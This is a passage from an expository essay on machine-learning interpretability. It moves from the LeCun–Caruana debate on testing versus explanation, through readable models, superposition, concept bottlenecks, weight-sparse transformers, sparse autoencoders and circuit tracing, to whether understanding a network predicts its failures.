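Each function $f_i$ has a shape determined by training and depends on a single input, such as age, so a doctor can view it as a graph. Caruana reports that the new model was as accurate as the best of the old networks. It also showed that chest pain and heart disease, like asthma, appeared to protect patients, presumably for the same reason. The rule-based model had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease. A readable model reveals only the patterns it has learned, which may not include every pattern in a network trained on the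 same data.

Caruana advises keeping asthma in the records and editing what the model has learned about it. He advises against deleting it, presumably because other entries, such as medication, could still reveal which patients have it. He also points out that an insurer predicting costs under usual care should use the pattern.

### LeCun against Caruana

On 7 December 2017, two months after debating Marcus, LeCun debated Caruana on whether machine learning needs interpretability. The debate took place at a symposium at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) in Long Beach, California. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the symposium's proceedings (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017), lists Caruana among the organisers, and NeurIPS (2017) lists Patrice Simard as the third debater.

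LeCun took the negative side. According to a viewer's summary of the recording, he mainly argued that testing is what counts in the end. Drug companies test in stages, starting with animals, and stop a trial if too many patients die. Doctors used aspirin without anyone knowing how it worked until about 1970. Caruana replied with the pneumonia case and argued that some faults in the testing show up only if people can interpret the results. LeCun conceded only that one has to test carefully.

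LeCun has kept to this position. Cassan's *AI in Healthcare*, on the website of the medical AI company Nabla, quotes him as saying at an event in December 2023 that "testing and clinical trials is really where the answer is". He also compared AI to a taxi driver, whom passengers trust although nobody can explain how the driver's brain works, and called most human explanations rationalisations. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, a reply to a speaker who had compared machine learning to alchemy, LeCun called understanding a good thing but said that working inventions have almost always come before the theory.

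Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, a paper for the same symposium, responded to the argument that humans can't explain their actions either. He noted that hardly anyone who says this stops asking other people for reasons. Human explanations are incomplete and sometimes dishonest, but they draw on knowledge of how the world works, which a list of weights does not. Lipton also criticised people who demand explanations from networks, because their favourite argument, that doctors won't accept an unexplained diagnosis, was rarely based on asking doctors what they wanted. His earlier paper suggests that passengers might trust a human driver more than an equally accurate machine because they care about which mistakes a driver makes as well as how many, and they can anticipate most of a human's mistakes.

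The comparison with drugs is stronger, because for a long time nobody could explain how aspirin worked. The philosopher Alex John London also uses aspirin as an example and, according to *Data over dialogue* (2025), concludes that medical AI should put accuracy before interpretability. *Trust in AI* (2022) adds that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that heart patients check their pulse after getting a pacemaker but gradually come to trust it. The device examples are weaker, because engineers do know how pacemakers work. They show only that users can do without an explanation.

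The contributor to *Perspectives* who discusses self-explaining models accepts that doctors can prescribe a drug nobody understands, but says that knowing how it works helps them judge which patients and conditions it will suit. Trials provide this information only for the groups they include.

### Would a trial have caught it?

In Caruana's example, testing on held-back records was not enough to catch the fault. LeCun could reply that this was never a proper test, and that a clinical trial would have caught the fault because patients with asthma would actually have been sent home.

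A trial might have revealed the problem, depending on how the researchers analysed the results. Suppose doctors treat 1,000 patients as usual and another 1,000 as the network recommends, with 50 asthma patients in each group. If the network sends all of its asthma patients home, the invented risks of 5% with usual care and 20% at home imply seven or eight extra deaths. With about 100 deaths in each group, chance alone typically makes the totals differ by about 13, so comparing total deaths would probably miss the problem. If the researchers looked at asthma patients separately, they would expect two or three deaths under usual care and ten under the network's recommendations.

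They would then need a reason to look at asthma. Here they had one, because doctors already knew it was dangerous, so a careful trial might well have singled it out. Caruana's argument is stronger for patterns that no one would think to check. Reading the model can also reveal a problem before any patient dies from it.

Other critics of explanation want trials too. Mayo quotes Babic and colleagues, who argued in *Science* in 2021 that regulators should ask for well-designed trials of high-risk medical AI and worry less about whether anyone can explain it. She also quotes Ghassemi and colleagues, who wanted tests on as many different populations as possible. Such tests would help with a model that had learned patterns specific to one hospital. But if every hospital rushes asthma patients into intensive care, records from a hundred hospitals will all contain the same misleading pattern, and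 only a test that changes the treatment can show what happens to those patients without intensive care.

### What a test can establish

Testing can show how reliable a model is even if nobody knows how it works, as long as the cases it meets in use come from the same source as the test cases. If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen cases, one can be 95% confident that its error rate on such cases is below 0.1%.

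In a blog post from the same month as the debate, *In Code We Trust?*, David Bau (2017) objected that testing can never be thorough, since even a 1,000-bit input has $2^{1000}$ possible values. But estimating average performance doesn't require trying every input, just as an opinion poll doesn't require asking every voter. The untested inputs matter when a rare mistake would be disastrous or when an attacker can choose the input, as adversarial examples show.

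Bau's other objection is more serious. Like Bengio and colleagues, he points out that the world changes after the test, sometimes in response to the model. Lipton gives the example of credit scores, which use the number of a person's accounts and the ratio of their debt to their credit limits. The scores were accurate for people who weren't trying to influence them, but people can improve their scores by opening accounts or asking for higher limits, without becoming any more likely to repay a loan.

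Testers can change the conditions on purpose, but they have to think of the right ones to change. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson of Sussex University let software design a circuit to tell two tones apart. After thousands of rounds of trial and error, the circuit worked almost perfectly. It used fewer components than a human engineer would have, and some of the ones it needed were not connected to the rest. When Thompson took the circuit apart, he found it relied on faint electromagnetic interference between neighbouring components. The circuit failed when he copied it onto another batch of components or changed the room temperature.

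Testing at several temperatures would have exposed this, but without knowing about the interference, there is no obvious reason to suspect that a tone detector depends on temperature. An explanation can thus make testing more efficient by showing which conditions matter. It can't replace testing, since even someone who understood the circuit would have to measure how much warming it could tolerate. Bau wanted more from explanations. He thought people shouldn't trust code unless they could understand some of the rules governing its behaviour, so that they could anticipate what it would do in untested situations.

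### Are symbols and rules easier to read?

Bau's demand resembles what nativists such as Marcus hope to get from explicit symbols. Spelled out, the argument for readability goes like this:

1. The symbols in such a system have meanings that people chose or can recognise.
2. The system's rules, written in those symbols, determine what it does.
3. So people can find out how it behaves by reading the rules.
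4. The individual weights of a network have no such meanings.
5. So systems built from symbols and rules are interpretable, and networks are not.

Step 3 fails when there are too many rules. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a person can't work out a decision in their head from a very large set of rules, however simple each one is. In a list where each rule applies only if no earlier one did, understanding rule 5,000 requires knowing the 4,999 before it.

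Decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions, have the same problem in a less obvious form. A tree that is 20 questions deep can have $2^{20}$, or about a million, different endings. Any one patient passes through only 20 questions, so the tree explains each decision perfectly, but nobody could survey all the endings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limited the depth of its trees so that people could simulate them.

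A linear model with thousands of inputs is no easier to interpret. Every weight in the 10,000-input classifier was visible, but checking the weights one at a time would not have revealed that an attacker could fool it with tiny changes. Lipton adds that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match the performance of networks, and this processing can make the inputs meaningless to a reader. He concludes that rule-based systems, trees and linear models are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a compact network can be more transparent than a large model of these types.

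Still, explicit rules have one advantage even in a large model, because anyone can search a list of 10,000 rules for the word "asthma" and question or delete what they find. The pneumonia team found its problem in roughly this way, without simulating the whole model. With an ordinary network, they wouldn't have known where to look.

But rules have this advantage because of their format, whether they are built in or learned. The pneumonia team's program learned the asthma rule from data. Wanting readable AI is therefore a reason to prefer certain formats, but not by itself a reason to prefer innate knowledge.

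### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for choosing a readable model from the start when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she objects to the common practice of explaining an opaque model with a second model.

Rudin objects that such explanations can't be completely faithful. If a simple explanation matched the opaque model in every case, people could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model on 95% of loan applications is wrong about the model's decision on the other 5%, and even where the two agree, they may do so for different reasons. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) repeats her example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's answer. The map explaining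 why a picture might show a Siberian husky can look almost the same as the one explaining why it might show a flute. If many explanations are possible, Rudin asked in Nautilus, "Do you just pick the one you 'want' to be correct?"

She also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. When the data are structured and the inputs are meaningful, such as a patient's age or a defendant's previous convictions, she finds little difference in accuracy between complex and simple models. She therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well.

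Rudin lists harms such as wrongly denied parole and a pollution model that rated dangerous air as safe, but Mayo is not convinced that they support this remedy. As far as Mayo can tell, many of the models were opaque because companies kept them secret, not because they were too complex to understand. She also doubts that readability would ensure proper testing. Researchers at Duke used a model to choose chemotherapy for breast cancer patients before anyone had validated it, and Mayo doesn't think it was a black box. A commenter on her post added that decision trees and rule lists are easy to follow, but that training on slightly different data can produce quite different rules, which makes them a poor justification for a decision about someone's life.

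The evidence that interpretable models are less accurate is mixed. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) states the usual view, that accuracy tends to rise as interpretability falls, especially on complex tasks. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two studies that tested this. The first, on 16 classification tasks in drug research, found that opaque models were only slightly more accurate than interpretable ones. The second, on real policy decisions, found no direct trade-off, but also found that supposedly interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. Even Caruana, whose additive model matched the networks on pneumonia, grants in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models* that the most accurate models usually aren't very intelligible.

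Rudin's claim is most convincing for tables of meaningful facts, which many high-stakes decisions rely on. It is much less convincing for photographs and text, where a single pixel or part of a word means little by itself. *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (2020) replied that most leading computer vision systems were not interpretable in her sense. Her proposed rule allows for this, since it forbids a black box only if an equally good readable model exists. If none does, the options are to accept a less accurate model, rely on tests, or find some way to understand the network.

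## Building interpretability in versus analysing a trained network

Rudin's advice to choose a readable model is hard to follow for photographs and text. Researchers who want to understand networks for such data either change the training so that the network comes out easier to read, or train it in the usual way and then try to work out what it has learned. Both approaches are difficult because a unit in an ordinary network rarely stands for just one thing.

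### Superposition

A network may need to represent far more concepts than it has units. The superposition hypothesis is that it does this by giving each concept a direction, a particular pattern of activity across many units, and letting the directions overlap. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

where $x$ is the list of activities in one layer, $f_j$ is the direction for concept $j$, and $a_j$ is how strongly that concept is present. There are many more concepts than units, but most of the $a_j$ are zero at any one time.

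Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent three concepts:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Tax | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, the next layer can multiply the two activities by that concept's two numbers, add the results, and turn a negative total into zero. A text about cats produces the activity (1, 0). The check for cats gives 1, and the other two give −0.5, which becomes zero. So two units can represent three concepts without error if each text is about only one of them. A text about cats and tax produces (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for both give 0.5, which is weaker but still correct. A text about all three produces (0, 0), so every check gives zero and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works well when concepts rarely occur together.

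This arrangement makes individual units hard to interpret. Unit 1's activation rises for cats and falls for tax and football, and no sensible name covers all of that. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. The three directions are orderly, but someone who looks at one unit at a time won't find them.

### What unlabelled data can't settle

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that a learner given only unlabelled data isn't guaranteed to separate the concepts by itself, as an empiricist might hope a good enough learner would. Suppose that two or more independent, continuous factors, such as an object's size and brightness, generate a collection of pictures. Infinitely many other sets of independent factors, each factor a mixture of all the original ones, could generate exactly the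 same distribution of pictures. Without some further assumption, a learner that receives only the pictures can't tell which set is the original.

The bell curve shows why. If size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ each follow a standard bell curve, the probability of a combination is proportional to

$$e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$$

This depends only on the distance from the centre, so rotating the graph doesn't change it. Now define two new factors by turning the axes 45 degrees:

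$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The rotated factors are also independent, and each still follows a bell curve. A program that starts from them, reverses the rotation and then draws the picture will produce the same pictures as the original program, with the same frequencies. For factors with other distributions, the proof works by stretching each one to follow a bell curve, rotating them, and then undoing the stretching.

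The theorem supports nativism about as much as the no-free-lunch theorem does. It shows that the learner needs an assumption, but a very general one can be enough. Suppose size and brightness were nearly always at a normal value of zero and rarely differed from it at the same time. On a graph, the pictures would form a cross along the two axes. If the axes were rotated by 45 degrees, describing a picture with one non-zero factor would take two non-zero numbers instead of one. If only a rotation could have mixed the factors, a learner that prefers descriptions with few non-zero numbers recovers them without knowing anything about size or brightness.

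The theorem also concerns representations rather than performance. A network that mixes its factors can make the same predictions as one that keeps them separate, so training for accuracy alone does not favour the interpretable network. Favouring it requires a further assumption, supplied either as labels or as a preference for sparse representations, in which most of the numbers are zero.

### Predictions that pass through named concepts

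Concept bottleneck models use labels. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trace the design to a 2020 paper by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues. One part of the network turns the input $x$ into a score for each concept on a list, and another part predicts the answer $y$ from those scores $c$ alone:

$$x \rightarrow c \rightarrow y$$

Training penalises wrong answers and also penalises concept scores that differ from the labels.

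A spam filter of this kind might compute

$$\text{spam} = 2 \times \text{asks for money} + \text{urgent tone} - 3 \times \text{known sender}$$

and block anything above zero. A message with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 gets 2.3, so the filter blocks it. An employee who recognises the sender can change the last score to 1. The total falls to −0.4 and the message goes through. This explanation of the final step can't be unfaithful, because it is the calculation itself.

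However, people have to choose the concepts and label the examples, and the filter can't use anything missing from the list. Later versions add a channel that recovers the information the named concepts leave out, but nobody has named what that channel contains.

Information can also leak through the named concepts. Suppose the network learns to score "urgent tone" at 0.8 for urgent messages from strangers and 0.6 for equally urgent ones from colleagues. Its predictions may improve, but the score now contains information about the sender, and a person who reads 0.6 as "fairly urgent" is mistaken. Changing a leaky score still has exactly the effect that the formula predicts, as Madsen and colleagues point out, but the score's name no longer describes it accurately.

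For large language models, the labels were the main obstacle. Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, automated the labelling. Their software tagged millions of documents, merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and labelled over a trillion tokens of text. They used the result to train Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion adjustable numbers that learns by filling in hidden tokens. Just before the output, it rebuilds its internal state as a sum of named concepts, other concepts that it found during training, and a remainder. The score for any token $y$ then splits up exactly:

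$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept accounts for.

To measure how the concept layer affects performance, they trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computation. The layer made predictions slightly worse, by about the same amount at every scale. Larger models recognised concepts more accurately, and a larger share of each prediction passed through those concepts. In a summary with the same title, Guide Labs (2026) reports that Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven standard tests, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, average 57.8%. According to the summary, Steerling-8B also outperforms models trained with comparable amounts of computation. It outperforms two of them, but LLaDA, which also learns by filling in hidden tokens,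 reached 61.8% with only about twice the computation.

The exact split of an answer into concept contributions covers only the last step. An ordinary transformer still computes the concept scores, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model. A reader could see that the concept "asthma" contributed to an answer, but not how the network computed the score for asthma.

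Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether people could correct Steerling-8B through its concepts, as the employee corrected the spam filter. They used 400 short medical cases, 144 of which contained a hazard that needed action. The model spotted 51 of the 144. The researchers then took the cases that a doctor had written for the test and adjusted the 20 concepts most closely associated with spotting each type of hazard:

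| Adjustment | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Detected hazards lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts, best fixed setting | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts, kept within their usual range | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts, switched off | 26 | 29 |

The adjustments did no better than random ones. Oddly, the best fixed setting switched the hazard concepts off. This is a poor result for a model whose selling point is control, but it comes from one task that the model was already bad at. The researchers also chose the concepts by statistical association, not by name. The test therefore shows that these concepts don't control the model's medical judgement in any simple way, but it doesn't show whether their labels are accurate.

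### Removing most of the connections

A preference for sparsity can be built into a network without labels. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code, using a design close to GPT-2's but forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each ordinary training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in every matrix and zeroed the rest. For example, keeping half of the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −1.2 gives 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.2. They started by keeping all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until about one weight in a thousand was non-zero in their sparsest models. With so few connections, a network can't easily spread a concept across many units.

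To measure whether this helped, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other part of the network frozen at its average activity. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. In sparse models, these circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

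Their clearest example closes a string. In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quotation mark must end with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit that handles this has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a unit, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. The circuit works like this:

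1. The opening mark arrives in a token such as `("` or `('`. In the first multilayer perceptron, one unit acts as a quote detector and is positive for both tokens. Another unit registers the type, and is positive for the double mark and negative for the single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The last token always has the same positive query, so it matches the opening mark and little else, whatever text lies in between.
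3. The head copies the type to the last token. A positive number favours a closing double mark and a negative number a single one.

As an invented example, suppose the opening mark has a match score of 6 and 20 other tokens have a score of 0. Attention weights each token by $e$ raised to its score, so the opening mark has a weight of about 403 and each of the others has a weight of 1. The opening mark therefore gets 403/423, or about 95%, of the attention. The head writes about +0.95 if the type is +1 and about −0.95 if it is −1.

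This account is complete except for the exact weights, which is rare for a language model. The two units and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task. But some of the nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data, and interpreting each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time. They could only partly explain more complicated behaviour, such as tracking a variable's type. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of these models remain uninterpreted.

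A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of the same ability. Making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but less capable, although enlarging it while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both qualities. Gao and colleagues haven't managed to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they write that such models "are unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

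### Does the circuit belong to the model?

The search for the smallest circuit is a kind of training, because it adjusts which parts to freeze until the answers are right. It could produce a circuit that the full network doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that this happens. Drori trained sparse models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits are smaller. He then invented a nonsense task, in which the model must continue a sentence about a male name with "is" and one about a female name with "when". No text teaches this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes.

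In another test, the model had to continue sentences like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" with "her". The two names always differed in gender in the sentences Drori used for the search, so a circuit could succeed by checking the second name and choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender. The full model can't have been relying on that shortcut, because it was right 81% of the time even when both names had the same gender. Many of the extracted circuits got nearly all of those cases wrong, which Drori attributes to the search rather than the sparse training. He also froze nodes at zero instead of at their average, and later suspected that this had made his circuits less faithful than Gao's.

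Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, collected the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. One weight in Gao's model, for example, matters at the words "import" and "from". The rule passes if switching the weight back on only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the damage, and switching it back on everywhere else undoes at most 25%. It also has to keep working on new text. These are the shares of non-zero weights with a rule that reliably passed:

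| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

So sparse training makes a difference that doesn't depend on the pruning method. Even so, about 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model had no reliable rule. Some of them may have a simple role that a short rule about neighbouring words can't express. The rules also show only where a weight matters, not what it computes there.

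Weight sparsity doesn't fully match what either side originally wanted. Designers build it in as a hard constraint, but it restricts only the network's form. Marcus wanted designers to supply objects, causes and variables, whereas this constraint supplies no concepts. The network learned its quote detector from data, as an empiricist would expect. LeCun expected a network to do best when designers leave it free to find its own solution. Gao's networks do become less capable under the constraint, but they also become more readable, which LeCun didn't count as a benefit in his argument. Steerling-8B is closer to Marcus's idea because people can read its list of concepts. However, software compiled that list from documents, and the list contains no rules for reasoning with the concepts.

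### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also add the preference for sparsity after training, without changing the network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train on the first one's activity:

1. They run the original model on a large amount of text and save its activity at one layer.
2. They train the autoencoder to turn each list of activities into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then to rebuild the original list from those features.
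3. They look at the texts that activate each feature and give it a name.
4. They change the feature in the running model and check whether the output changes as the name suggests.

In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activity, $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters. The example with two units shows what the second term does. The activity (1, 0) could mean cats at strength 1, or cats at strength 2 with tax and football at 1 each, since equal amounts of all three cancel out. Both rebuild the activity perfectly. The sparsity term prefers cats alone.

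In 2024, Anthropic used autoencoders to extract millions of features from one of its Claude models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But convincing examples don't show that the extracted features as a whole are the ones the model uses. Madsen and colleagues object that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features.

Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder captured 71% of the variation in the data. But three of them found only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The best type, TopK, found 43%. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activity fairly well even when most of the directions it finds are wrong.

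Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with ones whose training they restricted. They froze part of some autoencoders at random values, and in others they let each feature's direction move only a limited distance from a random start. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 for editing the language model's behaviour, compared with 0.72.

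This result is less damaging to autoencoders than it sounds, at least for the versions whose directions could move. Those directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so their similarity is close to 0 on a scale where 1 means identical. A 37-degree turn can raise a direction's similarity to any chosen target to about 0.6, so these autoencoders could still learn a good deal. The result does show that the usual scores aren't enough to establish that an autoencoder has found a model's real features.

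Some researchers doubt that a second network is necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". About 200 ordinary units were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost completely, and circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons made units look worse because researchers measured the output of each multilayer perceptron, where the units' contributions are already mixed together. Arora and colleagues measured the units before this mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This weakens the argument that superposition rules out working with units, but each of the 200 may still have other functions in other sentences.

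### Tracing a circuit in a production model

Features show what a model represents at one layer. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, connects features into an account of how the model reaches an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the procedure:

1. **Build a substitute.** They train a relative of the autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's multilayer perceptrons using features that are mostly inactive. A feature reads from one layer and can contribute to all later ones.
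2. **Fit it to one prompt.** They copy the original model's attention proportions for that prompt and add a correction for whatever the features get wrong. The substitute now gives exactly the same output as the original.
3. **Calculate the connections.** With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is its activity times a weight. A feature with activity 2 and a connecting weight of 0.5 contributes 1.
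4. **Prune.** Keeping only the most influential features typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections often remain, and people group and name them by hand.
5. **Intervene.** They suppress or activate features in the *original* model and check whether it responds as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the exact match in step 2 is guaranteed, so it isn't evidence about the mechanism. Without the corrections, the best substitute for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original in about half of cases. The test included only cases that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy words didn't inflate the figure.

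In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which would be unlikely if it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The graph also contained a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, much as the small variable-binding network kept its first-line trick.

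They also found that when the model writes a rhyming couplet, it often activates features for possible rhyme words before it starts the second line. Changing those features changed the word at the end of the line. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort even for prompts of tens of words. The method also does not explain why the model attends to one word rather than another, because it copies the model's attention proportions. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how their test model makes an acronym for "National Digital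 Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it mainly affects attention.

The substitute may also reach the right answer by a different route. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with a known mechanism. Because a feature can contribute to every later layer, the transcoder can replace a chain of steps with several direct links. This uses fewer active features, so training for sparsity encourages the distortion. The problem is serious for ruling out a hidden chain of reasoning, but less so for the Dallas example, where the graph showed an intermediate step and an intervention in the original model supported it.

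Finding information inside a model doesn't guarantee that anyone can use it to fix mistakes. Basu and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, on their medical cases. It detected only 45% of the hazards, yet a simple classifier trained on its internal activity ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98% of the time. Changing the features of a sparse autoencoder corrected none of the mistakes, but Basu and colleagues had trained the autoencoder on only about 63,000 tokens, while Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million. Pushing the model's activity in the direction that separated detected from missed hazards worked better. It corrected 19 of 79 misses, but made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had previously detected. The classifier's success also doesn't prove that the model could use the information about hazards, since a network can contain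 information that it never uses.

### Comparing the routes

| | Concept bottleneck (Steerling-8B) | Weight-sparse transformers | Circuit tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Exact for the last step, but a concept's name may not fit | Uses the model's own weights, but pruning can distort the circuit | Studies a substitute, so it depends on interventions |
| Coverage | Every output, but not how the model computes its concepts | A few simple tasks in full, and up to 15% of single weights | Useful insight for about a quarter of prompts |
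| Cost | Labels for a trillion tokens and slightly worse predictions | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Training the substitute, then hours of work per prompt |
| Largest models | 8 billion adjustable numbers | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | Commercial models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku |

Building interpretability in doesn't remove the need to check explanations. Madsen and colleagues criticise analysis after training because nothing in the training makes the explanations valid. The criticism is fair, and their model's last step avoids the problem. But a leaky concept and a badly pruned circuit can both mislead. Researchers needed interventions and new test cases to find the flaws in Drori's circuits, and an intervention to confirm the Texas step in Claude.

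The methods also suit different questions. A concept layer could show a company which topics influenced an answer, with modest drawbacks, but not how the model reasons. Weight-sparse training gives the most complete explanations of reasoning so far, but only for models far too weak to be worth selling. Analysis after training is the only one of these methods available for the models people use, and it explains the smallest share of what it examines.

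Gao and colleagues have tried to join the two approaches. They train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activity at each layer. In one test, they gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the quote type in the sparse model to single, and translated that change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit meant to make it end a line with a colon had a weaker effect. In a forum post about the work, Leo Gao (2025) says the goal is a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3. Its circuits would help people read much larger models only if networks of very different sizes solve problems in similar ways. Gao and colleagues consider this plausible but so far have only preliminary evidence for it.

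## Whether understanding a network makes it more robust

People who work out a network's circuits usually hope that a network they understand will also be more robust. Marcus expects interpretability and robustness to come together. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), a paper on image recognition, states a similar view as the "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", which says that a network will be robust if the changes that fool it usually make sense to people.

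The general assumption contains three claims: that understanding a network may let people predict its failures, that it may let people repair them, and that robust networks may be easier to understand. Any of these could be true without the others.

### Predicting a failure from a circuit

The best example of a predicted failure comes from the sparse Python models that Gao and colleagues trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. One task was to close a list. A flat list such as `[4, 7, 2` needs one closing bracket, and a nested one such as `[[4, 7, 2` needs two. The circuit they found works like this:

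1. A few channels carry a signal wherever the text has an opening bracket.
2. An attention head spreads its attention over the whole text and so computes the average of that signal.
3. A later head compares the average with a threshold. If the average is high enough, the head favours two closing brackets.

An average depends on the length of the text, but the right answer doesn't. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.1:

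| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Network's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]` | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 100 | 0.02 | `]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with three stray brackets | 4 | 25 | 0.16 | `]]` | `]` |

These numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of failure from the real circuit and then triggered them. Stray brackets in a code comment made the model close a flat list twice, and when a nested list was very long, the model closed it only once. The long-list failure also appeared in ordinary dense models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had analyzed. Studying a small interpretable network can therefore reveal a weakness that less interpretable networks share.

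A tester might have tried long lists without knowing the circuit. Stray brackets in a comment are a less obvious test, and knowing the circuit makes it easier to think of. A description of a circuit can be useful in this way even if it is incomplete. The one above leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 other units, and OpenAI reports that even partial explanations of harder behaviours helped predict what the models would do.

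However, a circuit can suggest failures that the full network doesn't have, as happened with many of the pronoun circuits that Drori extracted. Researchers therefore need to test a circuit's predictions on the full network, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists.

### Predictions from partial knowledge

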